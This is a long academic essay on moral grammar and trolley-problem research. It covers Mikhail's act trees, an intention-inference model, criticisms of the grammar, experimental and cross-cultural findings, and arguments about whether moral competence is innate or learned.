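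### Frank, Ned and Oscar

Frank's case matches one for which Mikhail has published a tree. Its contents are as follows:

1. Frank takes hold of the man (a means, and a battery).
2. He throws the man off the footbridge (a means, and a battery).
3. The trolley hits the man (a means, and a battery).
4. The trolley does not reach the five people (the goal).
5. The man dies (a side effect, and a homicide).

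Under the presumption of innocence, we assume Frank has the same goal as Denise, but his rescue works only if the trolley hits the man, which requires Frank to seize and throw him. His plan therefore includes three batteries. Because he directly intends what the grammar forbids, the principle of double effect makes no exception for him, and the verdict is "impermissible".

The presumption has to be narrower than Demont describes. It selects the goal, and the causal structure then determines which other events are means to that goal. If the presumption turned every bad effect into a side effect, as Demont says, Frank's batteries would be side effects too, and the model would classify his push as permissible.

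The tree also classifies the man's death as a side effect, because the trolley is stopped by a heavy body in its way and would stop even if he survived. In Mikhail's analysis, Frank acts wrongly because he uses the man's body without his consent, though most people would probably say that pushing the man is wrong because it kills him.

Applying the same rules to Ned gives this description:

1. Ned throws the switch (a means).
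2. The trolley turns onto the loop (a means).
3. The trolley hits the heavy man (a means, and a battery).
4. His body slows the trolley, and the five people escape (the goal).
5. The man dies (a side effect, and a homicide).

Turning the trolley does not by itself save the five people here, because the loop leads back to them. Ned never touches the man, but he needs the trolley to hit the man in order to save the five, so the battery is a means and the verdict is "impermissible".

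Oscar's description has an extra line:

1. Oscar throws the switch (a means).
2. The trolley turns onto the loop (a means).
3. The trolley hits the man (a side effect, and a battery).
4. The trolley hits the heavy object (a means).
5. The object slows the trolley, and the five people escape (the goal).
6. The man dies (a side effect, and a homicide).

The man stands in front of the object, so the trolley hits him before anyone is saved. Judged by the order of events alone, this case looks like Ned's. The two differ only in causal structure, because here the rescue results from hitting the object rather than the man. Hitting him is a side effect, all four conditions hold, and the verdict is "permissible".

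The table sets these results beside those of three simpler rules.

| Person | Battery | Moral grammar | "Never kill" | "Save the most people" | "Never shove anyone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | One, as a side effect | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Frank | Three, as means | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Ned | One, as a means | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |
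| Oscar | One, as a side effect | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |

The moral grammar's verdicts agree with the majority's in all four cases, though in Ned's case the majority is very small. "Never kill" and "Save the most people" each give a single answer for all four. Each person chooses between killing one and letting five die, so any rule that only counts and weighs deaths will treat the four alike, whether it makes killing one person as bad as letting three die or ten.

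### Other rules that fit the verdicts

The rule "never shove anyone" matches people's judgments much better than the other simple rules do. It fails only in Ned's case, on which people divide almost evenly, so the argument for a rule about means depends heavily on the contrast between Ned and Oscar.

Even a clear majority verdict about Ned would not settle which rule is right, because more than one rule can always fit a finite number of verdicts. Some alternatives are easy to rule out. For example, a rule against harming anyone before the good result has arrived correctly separates Denise from Frank and Ned, but it condemns Oscar. The rule "Do not harm a person whose absence would ruin your plan" is harder to dismiss. Without the person who is harmed, Denise's and Oscar's plans would still work, but Frank's and Ned's would fail. This rule therefore matches Mikhail's grammar in every row of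 the table without needing an act tree.

A new case could distinguish Mikhail's rules from the rival rule. Suppose the man on the loop is heavy enough to stop the trolley, and so is an object behind him. The trolley hits the man and stops. His body caused the rescue, so by Mikhail's rules the battery is a means and throwing the switch is impermissible. But if he had been elsewhere, the object would have stopped the trolley. His absence would not have ruined the plan, so the rival rule permits the act.

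Phelan discusses another case that challenges the grammar. Victor is in Frank's position, except that he drops the man from the footbridge by throwing a switch. Dropping the man and pushing him both use his body as a means, so the grammar forbids both acts. Yet 37% of participants thought Victor's act permissible, compared with 10% for the pusher's. The number of batteries might explain the gap, since Victor commits two and the pusher commits three. But the third is merely touching the victim, and Phelan doubts that people see this as a separate battery that the pusher knowingly commits. A dislike of shoving would explain the gap more simply. People could have both this dislike and a principle about means, in which case the grammar would be incomplete but not wrong.

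Researchers can also test the trees without relying on moral verdicts. If the trees are right, readers should agree that Frank saved the five *by* throwing a man off the bridge, but not that Denise saved the five *by* hitting a man. Watkins and Laham (2016), in *An investigation of the use of linguistic probes*, put questions with "by" and "in order to" to people who had read dilemmas about double effect, and got a negative result. Either people do not represent the stories as the trees predict, or such questions are a poor way of finding out. Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018), in *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, still defended act trees as a way of stating hypotheses clearly, and developed a method for testing them with a series of linguistic questions.

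### Intention as what the choice depended on

Mikhail's model treats a harm as either intended or not, and uses the presumption of innocence to settle the person's goal in advance. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) replaces both features. Its model infers what a person intended from which facts the choice depended on, and allows the answer to be uncertain.

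The model represents a decision as an *influence diagram*, a network that links a person's options to the events they would lead to and the value the person places on each outcome. The person chooses the plan with the highest expected value. To find out what the person intended, the modeller deletes part of the diagram and works out the best plan again. If the best plan changes, the deleted part was intended. The definition uses the smallest set of facts that has this effect, to exclude irrelevant ones.

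In a case like Denise's, suppose each of the five lives saved counts as 1 and the man's death counts as −1. Throwing the switch yields 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing yields 0. If the modeller deletes the man's being hit and killed, throwing the switch yields 5 and the person would still throw it, so the harm to the man was a side effect. If the modeller instead deletes the five people, there is nothing to gain from throwing the switch, so the person intended to save them.

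In Ned's loop case, the trolley would still hit the man and stop if we deleted his death, but it would go on to kill the five if we deleted the collision. Under the model, Ned therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him. Mikhail's rules gave the same result by tracing causes back from the goal.

The model also covers plans with several steps. In one case, a trolley is heading for one person. A switch can send it onto a side track with five people on it, but a second switch, before the five, can send it onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch endangers five people to save one, which looks terrible unless the person also means to throw the second. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to judge the first throw as part of the whole plan, and so to find it permissible.

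An onlooker rarely knows how much a stranger values the people on the tracks. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore start with probabilities for the person's desires and for the norms he or she follows, then revise them by Bayes' rule on seeing what the person does. In symbols,

P(I, D, N | A) ∝ P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I),

where *A* is the action, *I* the intention, *D* the desires and *N* the norms, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The presumption of innocence survives as a low starting probability that anyone wants to kill. Unlike Mikhail's version, it weakens by degrees. A man who turns a trolley away from two strangers and onto his own brother may believe that all lives count equally, or he may have been hoping for a chance to kill his brother.

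A final formula turns the inferred intention into a probability that people will find the act permissible. This probability is a weighted average of two scores between 0 and 1. One score, weighted 0.8, falls as harmful intent becomes more likely, and the other, weighted 0.2, rises with net lives saved. A hundred participants judged 11 arrangements of a track and a side track, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on each track. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.97, and a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95.

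This is an impressive fit, but all 11 arrangements had an ordinary side track. The experiment did not include the loop. For that case, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on the published finding that people accept it less readily. Mikhail's data allow a rough check of their formula. It gives an act that saves five people and kills one a score of about 0.87 if there is no harmful intent, and about 0.16 if harmful intent is certain. If hitting the man on the loop counts as an intended harm, these should be roughly the shares of people who accept Oscar's act and Ned's. The actual shares were 62% and about 48%. The weights come from different cases and participants, so an exact match is unlikely, but the formula predicts a gap of about 70 percentage points and the actual gap is about 14. Intention seems to matter much less on the loop than the model implies.

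Both models also depend on a person to prepare the material. Someone has to decide that the trolley hitting the man and the man dying are separate events, and that his backpack can be left out. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues offer a better account of Mikhail's fourth stage, the intentional one, but they take the causal structure as given.

### Where the "ought" comes from

Demont's main objection concerns the last of Mikhail's stages. The model is supposed to show how the mind gets from a story about what happened to a judgment about what someone ought or ought not to do. Demont looks through the stages for the point where an "ought" appears. Putting events in order and linking causes to effects do not produce one. Labelling a death "bad" only adds to the description, since an event can be bad without anyone being forbidden to cause it. Identifying Frank's goal only adds a fact about Frank.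 The "ought" appears when the model classifies the push as battery, because Mikhail has brought in a definition from a legal reference work.

Demont then asks how an ordinary person comes to have the concept of battery. Demont argues that no evidence could refute the claim that it is innate, because Mikhail can dismiss any awkward judgment as a performance error. If people learn it, the model can no longer explain moral judgment purely by what is inside the mind, as a theory of I-morality is meant to do.

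Neither part of this objection is decisive. The claim can be shown to be false if theorists have to give independent evidence for every distortion they allege. And something that came from outside the mind can now be part of it. Children learn English from other people, but linguists still treat an adult's knowledge of English as a state of that adult's mind.

Demont is right, however, that the earlier stages do not generate the "ought". Mikhail's grammar contains the rule that battery is forbidden, and the conclusion contains "forbidden" because the rule does. This would be a fault only if Mikhail offered the derivation as a proof that Frank really ought not to push. If people's minds contain a prohibition of battery, a description of their minds should contain one too. A grammar of English likewise contains rules about which structures are allowed, and linguists do not try to derive "allowed"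 from facts about sound waves.

Demont also objects that, according to the theory of computation, no general method can determine for every possible program whether it will eventually finish. Demont infers that a computational theory could never guarantee a verdict, whereas a rational person who understands a case always has one. But the impossibility holds for programs in general. Many particular programs certainly finish, and Mikhail's program goes through a short list of events in five stages. It is also doubtful that people always have a definite verdict, since their answers about the loop case change so easily.

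The definition of battery raises a harder problem than either of these. Suppose a stranger is leaning on the only emergency brake, and Frank knocks him to the ground to reach it, breaking the stranger's wrist. Frank has intentionally made harmful contact without asking, as a means to saving five people. The principle of double effect cannot excuse him, because it rules out directly intending a forbidden act, however slight the harm. Yet most people would presumably think Frank did the right thing.

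As Demont reports the definition, the consent that makes contact innocent can be express, implied or hypothetical, so Mikhail could answer that the stranger would surely have agreed to a broken wrist if there had been time to explain. But if Frank may knock down even a selfish stranger who would have refused, the consent that counts must be what a reasonable person would agree to. Deciding what is reasonable to ask of a stranger already takes moral judgment.

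## What experiments on moral judgment found

Mikhail's rules allow Oscar to throw the switch but forbid Ned from doing so. In the Moral Sense Test, thousands of people judged both cases, along with Denise's and Frank's. Most of them had never studied moral philosophy.

### The Moral Sense Test

Between September 2003 and January 2004, about 5,000 volunteers judged at least one of the four trolley cases on the website. They had found the site through press coverage, online forums or friends. Each visitor read three dilemmas and a control question with an obvious answer, such as whether a driver may switch his train onto an empty track to save five people. Hauser and colleagues left out the 2.7% who failed a control question and six people who answered in under four seconds.

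Since one story can affect how people judge the next, the researchers compared only people's answers to the first story they saw. 89% said that Denise may turn the trolley, and 11% said that Frank may shove the man. The figure was 72% for Oscar and 56% for Ned (55% in a later chapter by Hauser and colleagues). Both gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. On a measure of effect size where 0.1 counts as small and 0.5 as large, the gap between Denise and Frank is 0.78 and the gap between Oscar and Ned is 0.17.

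Hauser and colleagues then divided the visitors by nationality, ethnicity, religion, education, age, sex and exposure to moral philosophy. All 36 groups that were large enough to test accepted Denise's act more often than Frank's. The gap between Ned and Oscar was smaller, so detecting it took far more people. Only 16 groups were large enough, and the gap appeared in all of them.

Age, faith and schooling made little difference to which act participants preferred, but the sample was too narrow to show that the pattern is universal. Of the 2,646 people who judged Denise or Frank first, 2,218 were American, 24 were from India and 31 were from Brazil. The researchers could not compare nationalities for Ned and Oscar. All participants read English, had internet access in 2003 and chose to take a test of their moral sense.

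Groups can also rank two cases in the same order but disagree on the verdicts. Ned's act was acceptable to 61% of women and 49% of men. If a moral grammar must yield the majority answer, men and women would need different grammars, though 49% is so close to half that it is weak evidence for this. Martin argues from differences between the sexes, and from people's partiality towards the young and their own relatives, that either Mikhail's grammar contains the wrong rules or moral judgment does not work by a grammar of this kind.

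### What 56% for Ned means

A rule against using a person as a means forbids both Ned's act and Frank's, but most people judged Ned's permissible and only 11% judged Frank's permissible. Something other than that rule must account for the 45-point difference. Ned's and Oscar's cases are supposed to differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and the share of people who permitted each act differed by 16 points. May (2014), in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, considers this 16-point gap only weak support for the doctrine of double effect.

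If everyone judges by fixed rules, the 16-point difference means that at least 16% of people accept Oscar's act and reject Ned's. The share could be higher if others divide the cases the opposite way, but only about one person in six needs to have the principle to explain the results.

Answers from people who judged both cases give the principle little more support. When visitors saw Ned and Oscar in the same session, only 5.8% gave them different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues reasonably suspected that people were repeating themselves because the stories were almost identical. They therefore wrote to visitors who had seen one of the cases and had answered as the principle predicts, by rejecting Ned's act or accepting Oscar's, and asked them to judge the other. The 207 who replied did so an average of 20 weeks after judging the first case. Of these, 33% accepted Oscar's act and rejected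 Ned's, while the rest gave both men the same verdict.

May suggests a more modest rule, that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect, all else being equal. A person could accept this rule and still think that saving five lives justifies what Ned does. The rule fits the figures better, but it only ranks acts, whereas Mikhail's grammar has to determine which acts are permissible.

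### Explaining a verdict

Hauser and colleagues also asked some visitors to the Moral Sense Test to explain their verdicts. They sorted the explanations of 597 people who had accepted Denise's act and rejected Frank's. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it identified any factual difference between the stories and based the verdicts on it. The difference did not have to be a good reason, so the fact that Denise is a woman and Frank a man would have qualified.

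The researchers set aside 267 responses that were blank or added facts to the story, such as that a man's body cannot stop a train. Of the remaining 330, only 30% were sufficient. Some people attributed their judgments to a gut feeling. Others defended Denise by saying that five lives outweigh one and condemned Frank by saying that killing is wrong, without explaining why saving five people didn't justify what Frank did or why the ban on killing didn't apply to Denise. Among people who had read some moral philosophy, 41% gave sufficient responses, compared with 27% of those who hadn't.

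For Ned and Oscar, the researchers could use only the 68 people who had judged the two cases differently after the long interval. They set aside 45 of the explanations, and three of the remaining 23 (13%) were sufficient. Because the sample was so small, they estimated that the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 34%.

The 30% figure also depends on the decision to discard answers with added facts. Someone who believes that the man's body would not stop the trolley has a good conscious reason for condemning Frank, who would then cause a sixth death without saving the five. If all 267 discarded responses had contained genuine reasons, 61% of people could have explained their verdicts. That is too high, since some of the responses were blank. Hauser and colleagues also think that people make such assumptions because they cannot otherwise account for their answers. But the explanation alone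 does not show whether someone made the assumption before or after reaching the verdict.

### Unstated principles or afterthoughts

Hauser and colleagues argue that people who judge Ned and Oscar differently must be responding to some difference between the cases. Since most of these people cannot say what the difference is, the researchers conclude that an operative principle must guide their judgments without their knowing it.

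On Haidt's rival account, people have a feeling and no such principle. In his studies of *moral dumbfounding*, people stuck to a verdict after running out of reasons for it. According to *Reasons or Rationalisations*, they may say that something is "just wrong", or that incest is wrong "because it's incest".

Both views predict that people will fail to explain their verdicts, so this failure doesn't favor either view. It does count against Kohlberg's reliance on stated principles. But if people do have an unstated principle, their verdicts should follow it across many stories, including ones that don't involve trolleys.

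Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested this with 332 visitors to the same website. The visitors rated harmful choices in 30 stories on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The stories involved speedboats, sharks, fires and chemicals as well as runaway boxcars, and they formed 18 pairs, each designed to vary one feature. In one pair, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a boxcar so that the man's body will slow it down. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar and, as a side effect, drops a man in its way. The researchers then asked people why they had rated one choice in a pair as worse.

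| People rated harm as worse when | Pairs with a clear difference | Sufficient explanations |
|---|---|---|
| someone caused it by acting, not by failing to act | 6 of 6 | 81% |
| it was a means, not a side effect | 6 of 6 | 32% |
| the person had physical contact with the victim | 5 of 6 | 60% |

Two results favour an operative principle. Ratings shifted in the same direction in six different stories about means and side effects, which would not have happened if they came from a feeling that followed no pattern. Laziness can't account for the low figure of 32%, because participants doing the same task could usually explain why they thought acting was worse than failing to act.

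People also rationalised. In 29% of their explanations about means and side effects, they blamed a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button, or relied on facts that were not in the story. The figure was 10% for acting and failing to act. Many people could identify physical contact as the relevant feature but did not want to defend it. One wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive". This differs from grammar, since English speakers who learn the rule about "'s" do not usually think they were misled by it.

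These results have their own weaknesses. May points out that every participant saw both cases in a pair, which may have encouraged them to look for the difference the researchers had in mind. Most of the effects were also small. In five of the six pairs about means, the average ratings differed by half a point or less on the seven-point scale, which is too little to turn "permissible" into "forbidden".

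Cushman and colleagues also use "principle" for any feature that reliably changes people's judgments, whether or not it corresponds to a moral rule in anyone's mind. Hauser, Young and Cushman accept this distinction between features and rules in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, a reply to critics. They write "At present we cannot say" about whether their three principles are the ones that make up a person's moral knowledge. The difference between means and side effect might influence how people understand the story, before they judge it morally. May cites evidence that people regard harm as more intentional when it is a means. If that is the whole explanation, people may need only a general rule against intended harm. Hauser and colleagues propose looking for the same three effects in nonmoral judgments.

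### Personal force

Unlike Ned, Frank uses his muscles, a difference that Mikhail's grammar ignores. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) says that someone applies *personal force* when the force on the victim comes from that person's own muscles. Pushing a man with a pole counts, but shooting him or opening a trapdoor under him does not.

They gave each participant one of four versions of Frank's story, with Frank replaced by Joe. Joe pushed the victim with his hands, pushed him with a pole, opened a trapdoor with a switch beside the victim, or opened it with a switch far away. In every version the victim's body stopped the trolley, so a rule about means applies equally to all four. Moving the switch further away made no difference to how acceptable people found the act, and the experiment detected no effect of touching the victim. But people rated pushing him with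 the pole as less acceptable than using the switch beside him, a small to medium effect (0.40 standard deviations).

A story about an overloaded speedboat produced the same result. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave an average of 2.28 to pushing a passenger overboard by hand, 2.33 to pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 to accelerating so that he fell off. The effect that Cushman and colleagues had attributed to physical contact therefore seems to come from personal force.

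Greene and colleagues then asked whether force matters when the harm is a side effect. Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will save five people, and a man is in the way. In one version, Joe runs into the man and knocks him off the bridge. In the other, Joe has to push him aside to get past, and the man falls to his death. The 366 participants each judged one case, either one of these or a loop case like Ned's or Oscar's. Only the deliberate push received clearly lower ratings, and participants rated knocking a man off the bridge while running no worse than killing him by throwing a switch.

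The researchers checked this against 19 of the stories that Cushman and colleagues used. The average ratings are below, and higher numbers mean more permissible.

| | Without personal force | With personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |

Using someone as a means lowered the rating by 0.67 points without personal force and by 1.61 with it. A rule about means cannot alone explain why personal force made the drop larger, and a dislike of shoving cannot alone explain the 0.67-point drop. Greene and colleagues suggest that moral judgment draws on the system people use to plan their own movements, and that it reacts most strongly to a plan to achieve a goal by physically forcing someone.

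The same experiments provide some evidence about the explanations that Hauser and colleagues discarded. Participants estimated how likely Joe's plan was to work in real life. Those who expected it to turn out worse than the story said found it less acceptable, even though they had been asked to suspend disbelief. Some people may condemn the push partly because they doubt it would save anyone. However, participants gave their estimates after their verdicts, so the doubts could be rationalisations too.

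### Trouble with Ned and Oscar

People in the 2009 study judged the cases like Ned's and Oscar's about equally acceptable. Greene and colleagues attribute the earlier difference to the original wording. Ned's story mentions a heavy object on the side track, then says "the heavy object is a man". In Oscar's story, the man stands in front of the object. Calling a man an object could make killing him sound worse, whether or not the rescue depends on hitting him.

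May lists other experiments in which people accepted acts like Ned's or did not distinguish them from similar acts. A single failure to replicate the original result is weak evidence against it. Greene and colleagues, for example, compared groups of 152 and 74 people, and by the usual calculation, groups of that size would detect an effect as large as the original only about six times in ten. Several failures, together with a plausible fault in the wording, are stronger evidence, so the pair of cases now supports the principle of double effect less well than the six pairs in the 2006 study do.

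In 2010 Harvard University found Hauser responsible for eight instances of scientific misconduct, and he resigned the following year. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in federally funded health research, published findings that included fabricated data in his 2002 paper on how monkeys learn patterns of syllables. The office's findings all concerned experiments on monkeys, not the Moral Sense Test.

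The trolley results do not depend on Hauser alone. Young and Cushman classified the explanations, and many other researchers have found the difference between Denise's case and Frank's. The difference between Ned's case and Oscar's is less well established, but Mikhail found one of similar size in his data. The wording is enough to explain why others failed to find it, so there is no need to suspect fraud.

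### Trolley cases in other countries

The Moral Machine website provided much larger samples. It asked visitors what self-driving cars should do in unavoidable accidents, and also offered three traditional trolley cases: an ordinary switch, a loop like Ned's, and a footbridge. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people in ten languages.

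On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries. On a standard measure of the gap between two proportions, Awad and colleagues report a small effect of about 0.10 between switch and loop, and one about twice as large between loop and footbridge. The gap between switch and loop varied little among countries with large samples, while the gap between loop and footbridge varied considerably.

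An earlier project in 19 countries, which they summarise, had less uniform results. People clearly preferred the switch to the loop in 11 countries. In the other eight, where samples were mostly smaller, the difference could have been due to chance, and in two of them it was reversed. The Moral Machine's visitors were not representative of their countries, as about a third were young, college-educated men. Each visitor also judged all three cases, though in random order.

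The 51% for the footbridge is surprising, since only 11% of the people in the Moral Sense Test had permitted Frank's push. The gap may partly reflect differences between the two sites, which attracted different people and asked different questions. The Moral Sense Test asked whether an act was permissible, while the later site asked what the man in the story should do. But Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen over several decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. The judgment that Frank's push is impermissible had been the grammar's most secure verdict against sacrificing one person for five. If half of a younger generation rejects it, people's ranking of these acts is much more stable than their verdicts.

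Verdicts also varied by country. People were less willing to sacrifice someone in places with low *relational mobility*, where it is hard to find new friends and partners. Across the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with willingness at 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. Awad and colleagues suggest that this is because endorsing such sacrifices makes people seem less trustworthy, which is riskier where friends are hard to replace. If people merely keep quiet about what they think, countries differ only in performance. But the researchers also consider it possible that social pressure makes the idea of sacrifice unthinkable, in which case competence itself would differ.

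Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the experiments on personal force in 45 countries. People in all 45 were more willing to sacrifice one person for five at a switch than on a footbridge, according to *Beyond Trolleyology*. Personal force made acts less acceptable in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. Its effect again depended on intention in Western countries, but the evidence for this in Eastern and Southern countries was inconclusive and varied with the rules for excluding participants.

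Awad and colleagues think that a universal order calls for an explanation in terms of basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offer no evidence for this step. The objection is fair, because any society would have reason to teach a rule against shoving people to their deaths.

Most people in these studies also had a computer and the free time to answer questions on it. The few results from small rural communities are mixed. *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance among small-scale farmers in Nicaragua of sacrificing one person to save several. But *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that Indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to choose the greater good.

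### Intention in small-scale societies

In Mikhail's grammar, judging an act requires working out what the person intended. May describes an experiment in which participants judged a story about Grace, who puts white powder in a friend's coffee. Participants mostly thought she acted wrongly if she believed the powder was poison, even when it was sugar and the friend was fine. If she believed it was sugar but it was poison, they mostly thought her act was permissible, even though the friend died.

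People in small-scale societies may give intention less weight than Westerners do. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that all ten took some account of intentions, motives and circumstances, but that the Western societies gave them more weight. Awad and colleagues describe a starker difference, writing that some small-scale societies make no distinction between accidental and intentional wrongs. Barrett and colleagues conclude that moral judgment in industrialised societies may reflect fairly recent cultural norms rather than a permanent feature of human moral judgment.

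People can understand an intention and still give it little weight. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how people in Madagascar respond to incest. These people expect disaster to follow even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet they pay attention to intention when they discuss other wrongs, and even in cases of incest they understand the difference between knowing and not knowing. Astuti and Bloch argue that they are considering two separate matters, who is to blame and what such an act does to society. According to May, Western participants also tend to condemn accidental incest.

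People everywhere may therefore analyse intentions in much the same way, while the rules that use the analysis differ between societies and between kinds of wrong. In Mikhail's terms, people would share the conversion rules but not all the deontic ones. The evidence about accidents cannot show whether the principle of double effect is among the shared rules, because that principle depends on a finer distinction than the one between accident and intention. Denise knows that the trolley will kill the man when she turns it, so his death would not be an accident.

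## Whether the competence is inborn or learned

If people everywhere judge actions by their causes and intentions, evolution may have equipped them to do so, or every child may learn to, since people in any society need to tell an accident from an attack. Writers on the linguistic analogy often fail to distinguish the claim that people have a moral competence that a theorist can describe with rules from the claim that an inborn faculty, specific to morality, supplies those rules.

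Moral intuitions could reveal the rules in a person's mind even if the person had learned every one of them from parents and playmates. Judgments about spelling reveal learned rules in this way. People who read English can see at once that "nack" could be an English word and "ckat" could not. Few of them could state the rule that "ck" never begins a word, and probably no teacher ever mentioned it. A psychologist could use such judgments to work out what readers know about spelling, yet nobody thinks evolution supplied the rule, because writing is only about five thousand years old.

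In their reply to the philosophers Jesse Prinz and Ron Mallon, Hauser and colleagues say that researchers have to describe adults' moral knowledge before they can explain how children acquire it. A theory that does both has what Chomsky calls *explanatory adequacy*. Linguists could compare learning a first language with learning a second only because they knew in some detail what people were learning. Hauser and colleagues note that nobody had systematically made the same comparison for moral systems.

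### The poverty of the stimulus

The main argument for an inborn moral faculty comes from linguistics. English speakers turn "The man is tall" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who heard only short sentences like this might conclude that the first "is" always moves. That rule would turn "The man who is tall is in the room" into "Is the man who tall is in the room?" According to Chomsky, children never make this mistake, although they may go for years without hearing a sentence that would show them the right rule. He inferred that children are born expecting rules to depend on a sentence's structure rather than the order of its words.

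Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, sets out the general form of such arguments. With the distinction that matters most to Mikhail's grammar, a moral version would go like this:

1. Children come to judge harm done as a means differently from the same harm done as a side effect.
2. They have only a limited stock of commands, scoldings, praise and other people's reactions to learn from.
3. They have general methods of learning, which they also use to learn about food, tools and animals.
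4. Those methods could not get them from that experience to the distinction.
5. Therefore, something inborn helps them to reach it.
6. Whatever it is, it serves only morality.
7. Therefore, children have an inborn faculty specific to morality.

The fourth step is somewhat plausible. Mikhail argues that a person who judges by the principle of double effect has to keep track of goals, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery, and it is hard to see who would teach a child to do that. Most adults in the 2006 study by Cushman and colleagues could not explain the difference between means and side effects, so most parents could not teach it in words.

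The first step is less secure than it looks, because the effect is small even in adults. The philosopher Susan Dwyer, a leading defender of the analogy, also doubts that double effect is the right target. In *Mind Your Morals* (2008), a review of Hauser's book *Moral Minds*, she argues that such principles are too coarse to be inborn, and that people might not recognise the real ones. This view is reasonable, since linguists' rules are just as unfamiliar to speakers. But nobody can show that children could not have learned a principle until someone has stated it.

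### What children have to learn from

Dwyer's own 1999 version of the argument concerned a simpler distinction. Two- and three-year-olds already treat hitting as a different sort of offence from wearing pyjamas to nursery. They think hitting is more serious, hurts someone, and would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Parents do not explain this difference, and they punish both kinds of offence. Their methods vary widely, yet children all over the world seem to draw the distinction.

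Prinz (2007) replies in *Is Morality Innate?* that parents do show children the difference between moral and conventional rules. Studies of family discipline have found that parents tend to respond to moral offences with force and talk of rights, and to breaches of convention with reasoning about social order. Researchers have observed this in parents of three-year-olds, and in Japan and India. Other children teach the difference too, by laughing at a classmate who comes to school in pyjamas but getting angry with one who starts fights.

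Kim Sterelny makes a more general objection in *Moral Nativism: A Sceptical Response* (2010), arguing that adults organise the environment in which children learn, which makes moral rules easier to pick up. Dwyer answers such objections by saying that children develop moral capacities whether or not they get much explicit instruction. This is a good reply to the view that children learn morality from lessons, but children can also learn a great deal from stories and quarrels over toys.

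Small children are also often told what not to do, a kind of evidence they mostly lack about grammar. One form of the linguistic argument relies on the fact that children hear plenty of acceptable sentences, but almost nobody tells them which sentences are impossible. English speakers know that they cannot ask "What will Selim sell and his bike?", though no one warned them against it. This form of the argument therefore has no obvious counterpart in morality.

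It would be unethical to raise a child without moral guidance to see what happened. The closest case is that of Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a forest in southern France in 1799, apparently after growing up alone. Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, the doctor who looked after him, tested his sense of justice by dragging him towards a punishment closet after he had done his lessons well. Victor usually accepted punishment, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard took this as proof that the boy could feel injustice. But Prinz points out that Itard had spent a long time punishing Victor for stealing, and that even rats can react violently when they get a punishment instead of an expected reward.

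Nativists, who think the faculty is inborn, can still ask how children extend what they learn to new cases. Experience may teach a child not to bully, but it does not teach her that axe murder or embezzlement is wrong. Prinz answers that adults tell children not to harm others, which covers new cases too, and he challenges nativists to find an inference that children make without enough instruction to support it. The rule against harming others does cover axe murder, but it cannot distinguish Denise's case from Frank's, since both harm someone. The distinction between means and side effects is therefore a plausible example of what Prinz asks for.

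### Learning a narrow rule from a few examples

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) suggests how children might learn distinctions like this one. It relies on the *size principle*, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. Under this principle, when two hypotheses both fit the evidence and one covers only part of what the other covers, the evidence favours the smaller one, and more strongly with every example.

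May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this with dice. A friend has dice with different numbers of sides, from six to ten. She picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but they would be a remarkable coincidence with the ten-sided die. Each roll below six is 10/6 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one. Over 12 rolls, the ratio grows to about 459 to 1.

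Now suppose that Ella's nursery has a rule about a shelf and four kinds of toy: blocks, balls, cars and dolls. The narrow version of the rule forbids putting a toy on the shelf. The wide version also forbids leaving a toy there when someone else has put it up. There are four ways to break the narrow rule, one for each kind of toy, and eight ways to break the wide one. Ella sees the teacher correct five children, each of them for putting a toy on the shelf. If every kind of violation is equally likely to come up, the probabilities of seeing those five examples are:

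P(examples | narrow rule) = (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024

P(examples | wide rule) = (1/8)⁵ = 1/32,768

The first probability is 2⁵ times the second, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 32 to 1. Even if Ella had first thought the wide rule four times as likely as the narrow one, she should now think the narrow one eight times as likely. But if the teacher then corrected someone for leaving a doll on the shelf, Ella would have to give up the narrow rule.

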